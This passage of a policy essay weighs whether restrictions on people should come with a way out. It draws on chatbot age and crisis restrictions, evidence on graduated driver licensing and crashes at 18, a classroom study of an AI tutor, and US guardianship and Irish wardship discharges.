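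Reinecke and colleagues want the government to restrict features that make AI seem human or keep people using it for as long as possible. If a company removed such a feature for everyone, nobody would need to prove her age or wait until she was old enough, so the question of a way out would not arise. Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative supports the same approach. He argues that if society can prevent the harm without limiting anyone's liberty, it must do so even at great expense or inconvenience.

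The recommendation, however, covers only systems used by under-16s. A company that applied it to a separate version for that age group would still need an age check and a way for users to leave that version. Applying it to everyone would be hard paternalism with no way out for adults who knowingly want the features it removes, including lonely people who enjoy a chatbot with a personality.

Redesigning a product for everyone can't deal with dangers that depend on the person. Calorie figures are useful to most people but risky for somebody with an eating disorder, so removing them for everyone would be a poor solution. Redesign works best for features that hardly anyone would miss, such as a chatbot's pleas not to log off. Companies should fix those features before restricting people, and the claim to a way out would then matter for the restrictions that remain.

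### When is no exit owed?

The argument gives the security analyst no claim to a way out, because her restriction protects other people. She may deserve a fair and prompt decision for other reasons, but she can't argue that her improved skills removed the reason for the restriction. If a note concerns both suicide and a threat against someone else, the argument supports lifting only the part that protects the user.

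The claim to a way out doesn't apply to limits that have nothing to do with a particular person's competence. ChatGPT refuses to give anyone instructions for suicide, so a man who is no longer suicidal is no worse off than other users when it refuses him. When someone has asked for a restriction, her request can justify holding her to it. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders to release him. A gambler who signs up for a five-year block is in a similar position, and is owed the exit set out in the terms he accepted.

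The hardest cases involve conditions that won't improve. Suppose a bank's chatbot won't make large transfers for a woman with advanced dementia. The second step of the argument is that competence changes, but hers will only decline. Testing her every three months would distress her needlessly, and a promise to lift the limit when she recovered would be empty. She still has a claim to have mistakes corrected. Doctors sometimes misdiagnose dementia, and some causes of confusion are treatable, so her family should be able to ask for a new assessment when something changes. The bank should also restrict her no more than her condition requires, and still let her pay for her own groceries.

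A terminally ill 16-year-old is in nearly the opposite position. She may be entirely competent, but she won't live to turn 18, when her restrictions would end. An age limit seems fair because most teenagers only have to wait it out, but for her it is permanent. If OpenAI allowed only one exception to its rule at 18, she would have a strong claim to it.

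## Does a period of restricted practice make people safer once the restrictions end?

The best evidence comes from driving, because many governments restrict new drivers, lift the restrictions in stages and count the crashes. This system, graduated driver licensing (GDL), probably saves lives while the restrictions apply. There is much less evidence that it makes people safer afterwards, and researchers have linked it to more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds in the United States.

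### Three stages and several ways out

In the first stage, a learner may drive only with a supervisor in the car. After passing a road test, she may drive alone, except in conditions especially dangerous for beginners, usually late at night or with young passengers. In the third stage, she has a full licence.

New Zealand has had a graduated driver licensing system since the 1980s. Drivers in the middle stage need a supervisor to drive between 10pm and 5am or to carry passengers other than close family, such as a spouse or parent, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Final Regulatory Impact Statement*, an analysis of planned reforms. Northern Ireland started its own system on October 1, 2026. Jervis describes the new limits in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*. New drivers there must display a blue "R" plate for two years, according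 to nidirect's *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026).

Places differ most in what moves a driver on.

| Place | With a supervisor | Alone, with limits | What ends the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand until January 2027, under 25 | 6 months | 18 months, or 12 with a course | Time and a second road test |
| New Zealand from January 25, 2027, under 25 | 12 months, or 6 with a course or 60 logged hours | 12 months | Time without demerit points |
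| Most US states, under 18 | Often 6 months | Limits on night driving, passengers or both | Time or age; most rules don't apply to anyone who starts at 18 |
| Northern Ireland | At least 6 months | R plates for two years; drivers under 24 also have night-time passenger limits for six months | Time |

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) could prevent crashes in two ways. It reduces exposure to danger, for example by keeping 17-year-olds from driving at midnight. It may also teach them to drive more safely, by giving them months of practice in easier conditions before they face harder ones. The benefit of less exposure ends with the restrictions, but any benefit from learning should last, so only learning would prepare drivers for unrestricted driving.

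### Fewer deaths at 16, more at 18

In 2011 Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling published a systematic review for Cochrane of 34 evaluations of graduated driver licensing (GDL). Most of the programmes were American. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year (range 8% to 27% across five studies). Crashes that injured someone fell by a median of 21%. The falls were generally smaller for teenage drivers as a whole. Rates per head include teenagers who don't drive, so GDL can lower them just by keeping some 16-year-olds from getting a licence.

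In the United States, Chen, Baker and Li (2006) also linked comprehensive graduated licensing programmes to a fall of about 20% in fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers. McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010), in *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, found that fatal crash rates at ages 15 to 17 were 30% lower under laws rated good than under laws rated poor.

These falls are at the ages when the restrictions mostly apply. In a 2011 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall also looked at what happened after the restrictions ended. They counted the drivers aged 16 to 19 involved in fatal crashes in every state and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. They compared the three-month periods in which a state had GDL with periods in which no key part of it was in force. "Stronger" programmes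 limited both night driving and passengers, while "weaker" ones limited only one.

States that adopt GDL may differ from others, or may already have been getting safer. The researchers therefore adjusted for each state's usual crash rate and long-term trend, the season, unemployment, fuel use, and changes in speed, seat belt and alcohol laws. They also adjusted for fatal crashes among adults in the same state, which should account for influences that affect everyone, such as bad weather.

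The results are rate ratios, so 0.74 means that the rate was 26% lower with GDL than without it. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. The figures for stronger programmes appear in the published abstract, which the State of Connecticut (2011) reproduced in a notice about the study. Those for weaker programmes come from the submitted version of the paper, which is an appendix to Masten's (2011) doctoral thesis, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program*.

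| Driver's age | Stronger programmes | Weaker programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.84 (0.75–0.94) |
| 17 | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) | 0.98 (0.92–1.04) |
| 18 | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) | 1.10 (1.03–1.18) |
| 19 | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |
| 16 to 19 together | 0.97 (0.92–1.03) | 0.99 (0.95–1.03) |

Masten and his co-authors converted these ratios into numbers of drivers in fatal crashes from 1996 to 2007. They estimated 1,348 fewer at age 16 and 432 fewer at 17, but 1,086 more at 18 and 257 more at 19. The increases at 18 and 19 cancelled about three quarters of the reductions at 16 and 17, leaving a net reduction of 437. That net figure is uncertain because the combined intervals include 1.

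The submitted paper describes those three quarters as crashes that GDL delayed rather than prevented. That may be too strong. The data don't follow individuals, so the 18-year-olds who crashed may not be the same people the rules protected at 16. Even if they were, two more years of life would still be worth having.

Other studies leave some doubt about the rise at 18. Masten reports that Vanlaar and colleagues found 8% more driver deaths at that age under GDL, and that McCartt and colleagues found 3% more fatal crashes under laws rated fair but 4% fewer under laws rated good. None of the three results was statistically reliable, and Masten thinks McCartt and colleagues adjusted too little for other influences on crashes. But *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that a study by Fell and colleagues also linked strong programmes to higher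 rates at 18. A rise therefore seems likely, but its size is unclear.

### Why would crashes rise at 18?

Masten thinks the most likely reason is that some teenagers wait until 18 to get a licence because most states' GDL rules no longer apply at that age. They then start driving alone without the practice GDL requires. If more people do this, the average 18-year-old driver becomes less experienced, even if GDL harms no one who goes through it.

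A small shift in the share of beginners could produce a rise of this size. Suppose 20% of 18-year-old drivers used to be in their first year of driving alone, and these beginners crash at twice the rate of the others. If GDL raises the beginners' share to 35% and the number of drivers stays the same, crashes among 18-year-olds rise by 12.5%. These figures are invented, but they show how GDL could raise the crash rate at 18 without making any individual a worse driver.

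California's records fit this explanation. After the state introduced GDL, fewer people got a licence at 16 or 17 and more got one at 18 or 19. Those who waited could also skip California's compulsory driver education. The effect should fade as these late starters gain experience, and the estimates are smaller at 19 than at 18. But Masten couldn't repeat the check nationally because the federal counts of teenage licence holders are unreliable.

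People who wait until 18 to get a driving licence aren't necessarily avoiding the rules of graduated driver licensing (GDL). In a 2012 survey of 18- to 20-year-olds on delayed licensing, only 54% had got a licence before turning 18. The most common reasons for waiting were practical, such as having no car, being able to get around without one, and the cost. Some of these people would have waited under any rules, but GDL may still contribute, since a teenager who has little use for a car has even less reason to get a licence that won't let her drive her friends.

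Late starters seem less prepared. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow graduated driver licensing (GDL) rules and take driver education, did better in licence examinations than applicants aged 18 to 24, who were exempt. Practice may explain the difference, but so may money, because the younger applicants may have been more likely to have a car and a parent free to teach them.

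Another possible explanation for the rise in crashes is that GDL leaves its own graduates short of experience. A teenager may spend a year with a learner permit driving only to the supermarket with her father. If she has never been allowed out late, she has had little practice on dark roads, and at 18 she may drive them for the first time without an adult, in a car full of friends. If this is the reason for the rise, people who completed GDL should crash more once it ends.

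The best evidence comes from North Carolina, where Masten and Foss (2010) followed licensed drivers for up to five years. Drivers licensed at 16 under graduated driver licensing (GDL) crashed less than those licensed at 16 before it was introduced. GDL made no difference for those licensed at 17. Neither result suggests that GDL produced worse drivers. But the comparison for drivers licensed at 16 includes the months when restrictions still applied, so their fewer crashes don't prove that they learned more.

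Other changes in who drives, and how, could add to the rise. Teenagers who wait may need to drive more, or at worse times of day, than those who start at 16. Masten also notes that 18- and 19-year-olds drink more than younger teenagers, so the first months of driving alone may be more dangerous at 18 than at 16. That would make a shift towards starting later more harmful, but it doesn't explain why the shift happened.

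On balance, late starting is the best-supported explanation, though much of the evidence comes from one state. If it is the main cause, the exemption for people who start at 18 is a bigger problem than the end of the restrictions. The obvious remedy is to apply the rules to older beginners too, as New Zealand does, with shorter stages for people aged 25 and over. A 16-year-old there would have to wait until 25 to qualify for the shorter stages, and very few people would do that just to save some months on a restricted licence.

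### Is there any sign of learning?

If practice makes drivers safer, states that require more of it should have fewer crashes. Masten tested this by analysing the parts of each graduated driver licensing (GDL) programme separately. A minimum learner period of 9 to 12 months was associated with 12% fewer drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes than no minimum period (rate ratio 0.88, interval 0.79–0.99). But a requirement of 50 to 60 hours of supervised driving was associated with 11% more drivers in fatal crashes than no requirement (1.11, interval 1.03–1.21).

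Fifty hours of practice is unlikely to make anyone more dangerous. A state may require the hours without checking them, or may have introduced the requirement together with something else that the model didn't account for. Still, the result is a reason not to treat hours recorded on a form as evidence of skill. The long learner period could also work purely by keeping teenagers from driving alone, which would be a benefit of reduced exposure.

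Results from the Australian state of Victoria are more encouraging. In 2007 Victoria lengthened the learner period from 6 to 12 months and required 120 logged hours of supervised driving. According to New Zealand's Ministry of Transport, a 2017 evaluation found 19% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury among drivers aged 18 to 23 in their first year of driving unsupervised. This is close to the ideal evidence, because it concerns adults and measures crashes after supervision ended. But Victoria changed several parts of its system at once, and the Ministry acknowledges that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of the hours.

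Australian logbooks may also be a more reliable guide to how much learners practise than American requirements are. Safe System Solutions, a road-safety consultancy, told the New Zealand government that research had found logbook records to be highly accurate, which it attributed to checks, an app and public campaigns. In the same submission, which the Ministry of Transport (2026) released after an information request, it reported that average practice in Victoria had increased over time. If so, the rule increased supervised driving, which it had to do for its results to show whether practice makes drivers safer.

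There is some evidence that a long period of real practice helps drivers after it ends, but little that restrictions alone do. The most reliable benefit of graduated driver licensing is that it keeps beginners out of danger while they are young, which is worth having even if they learn nothing from it.

### New Zealand drops its second test

People may have to pass a test, as well as wait, before restrictions end. New Zealanders with a restricted licence currently have to pass a second practical test of about 30 minutes, in which they describe the hazards they see and how they will respond. The Ministry knows of only two other places that require one, the Canadian provinces of Ontario and British Columbia. Alberta and New South Wales have recently dropped theirs.

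New Zealand will do the same on January 25, 2027. The government consulted the public from April to June 2025 and announced its decision in February 2026, according to the Ministry of Transport's *driver licensing system*. It had first planned the change for July 2026. SunLive's *Full licence test scrapped for most Kiwis* (2026) confirmed on November 17 that most drivers will be able to apply for a full licence online, though people converting certain overseas licences will still have to take the test.

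New Zealand will partly replace the later driving test with a requirement for a clean record. According to *Changes to getting a car licence*, from the national transport agency (NZTA), a driver who gets demerit points for a traffic offence will have to spend another six months on a restricted licence, and six more if it happens a second time. The agency will also move the hazard questions into the earlier test, which people take before they drive alone.

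The minimum time for a driver under 25 to get a full licence won't change. It is now 24 months, or 18 with an approved course. Under the new rules, drivers will need 12 months with a supervisor and 12 alone with limits, and a course or 60 logged hours will reduce the total to 18. The main change is that six months of the standard route will move from driving alone with limits to driving with a supervisor.

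The government's main reason was access. The three tests cost 362.50 New Zealand dollars in total, and applicants also need a roadworthy car and time off work or school. A study for the transport agency found that about three in ten new drivers get stuck on a learner or restricted licence or progress slowly. The causes included cost, access to cars and test centres, and test anxiety. In July 2025 about 557,000 people held one of these two licences, though not all of them were stuck. If ending the restrictions requires money and a car, some people will stay restricted long after they can drive well.

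The evidence on safety is thinner:

- A 2019 evaluation found that fully licensed drivers were 23% less likely to crash than restricted drivers. The Ministry points out that experience or personality could explain this, so the test can't take the credit.
- An evaluation in New South Wales found that two years without an offence predicted later crashes better than an exit test did. The two together predicted them best.
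- In Queensland, drivers who failed a hazard perception test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year.

The New South Wales finding supports the clean-record rule, but it's a weak reason to abolish the test, since keeping both would identify more of the dangerous drivers. The Queensland finding supports testing people for hazards before they drive alone. Neither study shows what happens when a country removes a second test. Even if a driver's record predicts crashes, requiring a clean one may not prevent them, because careful people already keep clean records and the rule won't necessarily make careless people careful.

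In April 2022 the Ministry recommended keeping the test, after a limited analysis found that drivers who hadn't progressed to a full licence had higher odds of a crash causing death or serious injury. That comparison has the same weakness as the 23% figure, because people who don't progress differ from those who do. By July 2025 the Ministry supported removing the test, but only if the government strengthened other parts of the system.

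Safe System Solutions opposed removing the second test without further safeguards. It reported that 23% of young drivers fail that test and argued that they would now get a full licence before they were ready. It's not clear how many of them are dangerous, since a nervous driver can fail on a bad day. The consultancy's other example is stronger. Someone could pass the restricted test, spend the whole restricted period abroad without driving, and come home to a full licence with a clean record.

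A clean record also depends on whether the police see the offences. About 20% of restricted drivers have demerit points, but a teenager who speeds every night on an empty country road may have none. The consultancy wanted at least 60 hours of supervised driving for everyone under 25. The government adopted the number, but as an optional way to halve the learner period. The transport agency recommends at least 120 hours.

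Under the new process, drivers still have to apply to leave the restricted licence, and those who apply online need a verified digital identity. SunLive reports that only people whose restricted licence is less than two years old can apply online. A driver under 25 with two sets of demerit points has to wait exactly two years, so she may lose the online option just as she qualifies.

New Zealand could provide better evidence than it had when it decided to remove the test. Safe System Solutions recommended an independent evaluation after three to five years. Any evaluation will have trouble isolating the effect of removing the test, because the longer learner period, the hazard questions and the demerit rule all start on the same day. Any of these changes could explain a fall in crashes, and supporters of the test will blame its removal for a rise, even though that might not be the cause.

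### What carries over to chatbots?

Researchers who study graduated driver licensing (GDL) have a reliable count of the harm, which nobody studying chatbots has. *Sex and racial/ethnic disparities in motor vehicle crash fatalities among U.S. Teens* reports that 22,997 Americans aged 15 to 19 died in crashes from 2015 to 2023. No comparable register covers people harmed by chatbots. If a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, investigators may not agree on how much it contributed, and no database records people who gradually stop thinking problems through for themselves.

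The effect of an exit may be modest, so the number of cases matters. The JAMA study covered more than 131,000 teenage drivers in fatal crashes, yet its estimate of the increase in fatal crashes at 18 under stronger programmes still ranged from 1% to 23%. A chatbot company that knew of a few dozen serious cases couldn't detect a change of that size. It could measure more common things, such as whether users believe false answers or how often they try to stop using the product and fail. But a user might do well on these measures and still come to harm.

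Driving also changes little from year to year, so a driver who has learned to judge a gap in traffic will still need that skill decades after the restrictions end. A chatbot can change several times in a year. A 16-year-old who learns that a model often invents sources has learned something useful, but the next model may invent fewer and be much more persuasive when it does. General habits, such as checking important claims elsewhere, probably carry over better than knowledge of one model's faults.

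What people do during the restricted period differs too. A learner driver uses the same roads as everyone else, with somebody beside her who can tell her to slow down. A teenager on ChatGPT's restricted version mostly uses a tamer product by herself, until OpenAI switches her account to the adult version at 18. That reduces her exposure to what she will meet later, but gives her little practice in handling it. If driving is a guide, the teen version may protect her while she uses it without making her safer afterward.

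AI restrictions are also easier to avoid than graduated driver licensing (GDL). An American teenager who wants to escape GDL has to wait until she is 18 to drive alone, and the wait itself keeps her safe for a while. A teenager who dislikes a restricted chatbot can try a false birth date or open another company's chatbot the same evening. The company that restricted its chatbot might then record fewer harmful conversations among its young users, even if those conversations had only moved elsewhere.

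The closest experiment with AI comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to practise maths in one of three ways over four 90-minute sessions. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints rather than answers. Teachers helped design the hints, and the tutor also had the correct solutions.

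Students who practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who had no AI, and those who practised with the tutor scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without computers. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. They had apparently used it to get answers, and they didn't realise that they had learned less. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

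The guardrails therefore prevented most or all of the damage to learning, but students who had them did no better on the exam than students who used books and notes. Practice scores would have been a very misleading test of readiness, since the students with the tutor were far ahead in practice but lost that lead when they had to work alone. A company could make the same mistake if it judged a teenager by how well she performed inside a guarded product.

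Bastani and colleagues gave students an exam without AI, whereas a teenager who turns 18 keeps the chatbot and loses the restrictions. Their study therefore doesn't show what students used to the restricted tutor would do with an ordinary chatbot. They might have kept asking for hints, or they might have started copying its answers at the first opportunity. Four maths sessions also provide little evidence about the effects of several years of use, or about emotional dependence.

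A company could study the end of restrictions directly by recruiting volunteers who are about to turn 18. It could randomly assign them either to have all the restrictions lifted overnight, as usual, or to have them lifted one at a time over a few months. The groups would be treated differently only after they turned 18, so the study wouldn't expose minors to extra risk. A year later, outside researchers could compare how well the groups spot false answers, how much they rely on the chatbot and how they are feeling.

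Researchers would have to track people who switched to another chatbot, since those who leave may be the ones who found the restrictions hardest to bear. They would also need a separate comparison with people who first used a chatbot at 18. Late starters may account for the extra crashes among 18-year-old drivers, and a chatbot study without this comparison could miss the equivalent group.

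## Why do guardianships so rarely end?

Guardianships rarely end because somebody usually has to go to court to end them, and the people who could do that often don't know how or don't want to. A new driver in New Zealand gets out of her restrictions mainly by waiting, but an adult under guardianship who waits will probably stay under it for life. This can happen when a restriction ends only by petition, and Ireland has recently tried adding a deadline.

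### 275 cases in three years

A guardianship order transfers most of an adult's basic rights to someone else. Every US state lets a court end the order and give the rights back, which lawyers call restoration. *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) sets out the grounds. The court may find that the person has regained the ability to make decisions, or that she now has enough help from other people to manage without a guardian. New evidence may also show that she doesn't meet the legal test for guardianship.

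Few people get that far. The American Bar Association's Commission on Law and Aging and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology studied restoration and found 275 termination cases over three years in the four states that took part, or about 23 per state per year.

Nobody can turn that into a rate without a reliable count of the adults under guardianship. If the four states had 40,000 such adults (an invented figure), about 0.2% of them would have had a termination case each year. If they had 10,000, the rate would be 0.9%.

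Both figures are low, but a low rate doesn't prove that courts are keeping people under guardianship who should be out. Many of those under guardianship have dementia and won't recover. A count of termination cases can't show how many people should be out. To learn that, someone would have to reassess everyone under guardianship, including those who never asked, as Ireland is now attempting to do.

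### Obstacles to a petition

In 2018, twelve states guaranteed a court-appointed lawyer to a person trying to end her guardianship. Elsewhere she had to find her own, and few people in her position can pay for one. Some lawyers also hesitate to represent her because a court has found that she can't make her own legal decisions, which leaves it unclear whether she can hire or instruct a lawyer. Under the bar association's model rules, lawyers should treat such a client like any other unless they reasonably believe she is at risk of substantial harm. Legal services lawyers handled all three successful cases that Wood and Pogach describe. Three cases chosen because they succeeded can't show how much difference a lawyer makes, but probably few people win alone.

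The guardian may oppose a petition to end the guardianship. Some guardians worry that the person will be exploited, and those who charge fees lose them when the order ends. Wood and Pogach point out that opposing the petition can conflict with a guardian's duty to help the person develop self-determination.

One of their cases shows how a guardianship order can outlast its purpose. A woman in her mid-thirties in Washington, DC, had a medical crisis and couldn't consent to life-saving treatment, so a court made a relative her guardian. She survived and moved to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian wouldn't help plan the move. It took a court case to get her rights back, even though the emergency was over.

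The 2017 uniform guardianship act, a model law that states can adopt in whole or part, requires a guardian to tell the court immediately if the person becomes able to exercise rights she had lost. The National Guardianship Association's standards go further and require guardians to seek to end or narrow the order, even if the only reason is that the person wants to challenge it. But both rules depend on the guardian, who may not have noticed that anything has changed.

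Evidence that a person no longer needs a guardian can also be hard to get. Courts usually rely on a clinician's report and on how the person comes across in court. Some also listen to friends, relatives or caregivers. A clinician who meets her once may learn her diagnosis and her score on a memory test, but not whether she can pay her rent. Her friends might know, but only if her guardian has let her try. If he has paid every bill for ten years, she has no record of paying bills, which would have been some of the best evidence for ending the guardianship.

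### Who has to prove what?

In most of the states whose standards Wood and Pogach report, the person under guardianship had to prove that she no longer needed a guardian. Seven states required her to show that this was more likely than not, and eight required clear and convincing evidence, which is harder to provide.

The uniform act shifts most of this burden. She has to produce only enough evidence for an initial, or prima facie, case. Anyone who opposes her must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the grounds for a guardianship still exist.

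This matters most when the judge is unsure. Courts don't attach a percentage to clear and convincing evidence, but suppose it means being at least 75% sure. If she has made her initial case, the outcomes would be:

| Judge's confidence that she can manage without a guardian | She must show it is more likely than not | She must show it by clear and convincing evidence | Uniform act |
|---|---|---|---|
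| 30% | Guardianship continues | Guardianship continues | Guardianship ends |
| 60% | Guardianship ends | Guardianship continues | Guardianship ends |
| 80% | Guardianship ends | Guardianship ends | Guardianship ends |

The result at 30% is uncomfortable because the judge thinks she probably still needs a guardian. The argument for accepting it is that taking away someone's rights should require strong proof for as long as the restriction lasts, not only on the day it starts. The court's earlier finding that she was incapable should still count for something, as an opponent could point out, but a finding from 2016 is weaker evidence of her capacity in 2026 than it was in 2017. The harm from a mistake matters too, because a woman who regains control of her savings too early may lose them to a fraudster, and a later hearing would not recover them.

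In 2018, only two states followed this part of the uniform act, and eighteen had language similar to another part, which gives people the same procedural protections at the end of a guardianship as at the start. More states may have adopted either part since then.

Even under the uniform act, somebody has to start a case to end the guardianship. National standards for probate courts, which handle guardianships, tell judges to consider periodically whether an order is still necessary, but a busy court can easily neglect this. Ireland's legislature went further and ordered a review of every adult in the system.

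### Ireland orders everyone out

Wardship, the older Irish form of guardianship, operated under the Lunacy Regulation (Ireland) Act 1871. When the High Court found that someone was "of unsound mind" and unable to manage her own affairs, it appointed a "committee", often a single relative despite the name, to handle daily matters under the court's supervision. If no relative was suitable, the court could appoint a public official called the General Solicitor. Some families told researchers that wardship had followed an inheritance or compensation for a medical injury.

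The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 replaced this system, though most of it took effect only on April 26, 2023. The Act gave the court three years to review every adult ward and discharge them. If the court finds that a ward can make her own decisions, she leaves without formal support. If she needs help to make them, she needs a co-decision-maker, who makes agreed decisions jointly with her. If that isn't enough, the court appoints a decision-making representative to decide for her, following her will and preferences as far as practicable.

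The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) is the main account of what happened next. The Authority, a state body that advises the Irish government, obtained figures from the office that runs wardship, observed court hearings, and interviewed wards, their committees and professionals.

| Adults in wardship, April 26, 2023 to November 30, 2025 | Number |
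|---|---|
| On the register at the start | 2,173 |
| Admitted during the period | 166 |
| Discharged | 250 |
| Died during the period | 210 |
| Already dead at the start, but still on the register | 277 |
| In wardship at the end | 1,602 |

The register was out of date, and 1,896 wards were actually alive at the start. Almost as many wards died over the next 31 months as left. At the average pace of about eight discharges a month, the court would have needed more than 16 years to discharge the other 1,602.

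People were also still entering wardship, because the 2015 Act let applications already before the court go ahead. Many of these came from state bodies, including the Health Service Executive, which runs public health care. Applicants could have switched to the new law but seldom did. In one hearing the researchers observed, the court admitted somebody to wardship and immediately discharged them.

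Very few wards asked to be discharged. By March 2025 nobody had requested a discharge for 1,469 of them, according to the Law Society Gazette's *1,469 wards of court remain, despite deadline* (2025). Of the 1,602 people still in wardship that November, only 58 had started their case themselves. The court had started 602 cases, relatives and other private committees 505, and the General Solicitor 371.

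This is surprising, because Ireland had removed several of the American obstacles. Wards could get legal aid, and after some early confusion the Legal Aid Board decided not to recover its costs from them. The law required a review, so nobody had to persuade a judge that one was worthwhile. If so few people petition under those conditions, giving Americans lawyers and an easier burden of proof would probably help those who already want to leave, but might not produce many more petitions.

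### Why wards and their families held back

The researchers interviewed people about 27 wards or recent former wards. In 11 cases the ward couldn't take part, so the researchers spoke only to the committee. They also interviewed 36 professionals, including judges, lawyers and doctors.

Many wards knew little about the process. The wardship office had sent newsletters and held 41 online question-and-answer sessions, but some relatives admitted ignoring its letters, and others weren't comfortable online. The office didn't start holding information days in person until January 2025, almost two years into the three-year period. Families called them "brilliant", and many started an application on the spot. Some care providers tried to start one for a resident but were wrongly told that only the committee could.

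Money was a bigger worry. The court managed the wards' funds, and for about a quarter of them it held more than €250,000. On discharge, that money passes to the former ward, to the ward and a co-decision-maker jointly, or to a representative. One committee, whom the study calls Sarah, found the prospect frightening and asked who was going to help her. Another said that €3 and €30,000 meant the same to their relative. At an information day, a young man looked forward to spending his money as he liked, while his parent expected him to spend it all within a year.

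Families also valued the High Court's power to order the health service to act when it was slow to provide care. Some relatives expected the new Decision Support Service, which registers and supervises the people who help former wards, to do the same, but that isn't part of its role.

Much of what families wanted to keep about wardship did not restrict anyone. The state could have kept managing money for former wards who asked it to, and an early draft of the law would have allowed for a central fund, but parliament dropped that provision. Families therefore had to choose between wardship with its services and freedom without them, and it isn't surprising that many waited to see how others got on first.

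Some of the wards were afraid of making decisions alone. Ronan, one of the wards in the study, said he didn't think he would make good decisions, and that he knew this from experience. Jennifer had avoided finding out about discharge because she didn't want to take over by herself. The Authority distinguishes between the capacity to manage money and experience of managing it. Somebody can pass an assessment without ever having paid an electricity bill, so the Authority recommends practical help after discharge to build what it calls the "decision-making muscle".

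Those who had left wardship were mostly glad. Patricia, who already rented her own flat and did her own shopping, said discharge had given her freedom. Morgan, who said wardship had made him feel like a criminal, at first wondered whether he could cope with the responsibility. He now has a job, lives independently and is proud of having managed it.

However, only five of the people in the study had completed the process. Four had left with no formal support and one with a co-decision-maker. None had a representative, although the court appointed one for 78% of the people it discharged. The accounts of freedom therefore come from the people who gained the most freedom. A minority of wards also said that wardship had little effect on their daily lives, and some professionals thought judges had already made it much more flexible than the 1871 Act suggests.

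### Should a court make people leave?

The president of the High Court, David Barniville, was in charge of wardship and didn't want to force anyone out of it. In March 2025 he told the Irish Times that having to force people to restore their autonomy was "pretty incongruous". He thought compulsion would damage the new system. One legal professional similarly told the Authority's researchers that the law was meant to give people back their autonomy, and that dragging them through the process defeated that purpose.

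This argument is reasonable when the ward herself objects. Jennifer doesn't want to leave, and compulsory discharge would mean a capacity assessment, a court hearing and a new arrangement she never asked for. But in many cases it was the committee that hadn't applied, and a relative's reluctance is weak evidence of what the ward wants. Another professional made this objection, pointing out that the law's principles exist to protect the ward, not the committee. A ward who has spent twenty years being told what to do may also not think of applying, or may assume it isn't up to her. Several interviewees talked about discharge that way, as something for the judge to decide.

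As a compromise, the court could start every review itself and then give great weight to what each ward said about the outcome. This wouldn't force anyone to live without help, but every ward would have to go through an assessment.

In October 2025, seven months after his interview and with only six months left before the deadline, Barniville put all the remaining cases on the court's list. The court discharged 72 people in the first 16 months, 86 in the following year, and 92 in the three months to the end of November 2025. The listing probably explains only part of that increase, because the court had also simplified the paperwork in June and let more doctors carry out assessments. Even at the new pace, the court would have needed more than four years to deal with the remaining cases.

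### A deadline that moved

About 1,400 wards were still waiting by March 17, 2026, according to *Capacity for change* (2026) by Áine Hynes, who chairs the Law Society of Ireland's task force on mental health and capacity law. This is the latest published count.

Two weeks later, Ireland changed the law. The Irish Statute Book's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) lets the court extend the deadline for an individual ward if there is good reason and it is in the interests of justice. A further extension requires exceptional circumstances. All the extensions together can't exceed 18 months or run past October 25, 2027. The court can grant an extension without the ward taking part, but must then notify her as soon as practicable.

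October 25, 2027 is the final date for people who were already adult wards. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) calls it an "absolute end-stop", but it does not apply to wards who reach 18 during the changeover, for whom the Act sets only the 18-month limit.

Hynes criticised the case-by-case approach before it became law. The court was late because it had too many cases, and it would now also have to consider around 1,400 extensions, with judges sitting over the Easter break. She would have given everybody perhaps another year, and required individual reasons only after that. Her plan would have taken less of the court's time and left more for discharges. The government's version at least makes a judge look at each ward's case and say why it is late, but with so many to get through in a few weeks, it's doubtful that judges could look closely at each one.

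More basically, the original deadline didn't make clear what would happen to a ward whose case was unfinished when it passed. In *Legislative amendments to Part 6 of the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, the Government of Ireland gave removing that uncertainty as a reason for the amendment. The amendment doesn't deal with what happens if the court misses the new date too.

Parliament could have made wardship lapse automatically in April 2026. That would have guaranteed an exit for Patricia or Morgan, but it might have left a man with a severe brain injury and a large compensation award with nobody authorised to spend the money on his care. Automatic expiry works better when the person doesn't also rely on the restriction for something they need. If OpenAI's note about a user's crisis lapses on a set date, ChatGPT answers that user more openly, and nobody has to take over their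 affairs.

Still, the deadline reached wards who would never have started a case themselves, which a right to petition hadn't done. By spring 2026 every remaining ward had a case before the court. But the deadline didn't provide the judges, doctors and lawyers needed to decide those cases, so most wards had to wait.

### Discharged to a representative

Of the 250 people the Irish court had discharged by November 2025, 33 left with no formal support, 22 with a co-decision-maker and 195 with a representative. The court therefore found that 13% of these people, whom it had once declared to be of unsound mind, could make their own decisions unaided. This gives a rough idea of a proportion that American researchers can't measure. The 250 weren't a random sample, and the proportion among the other wards could easily be lower if the most capable people left early, but even 5% of 1,602 wards would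 be 80 people.

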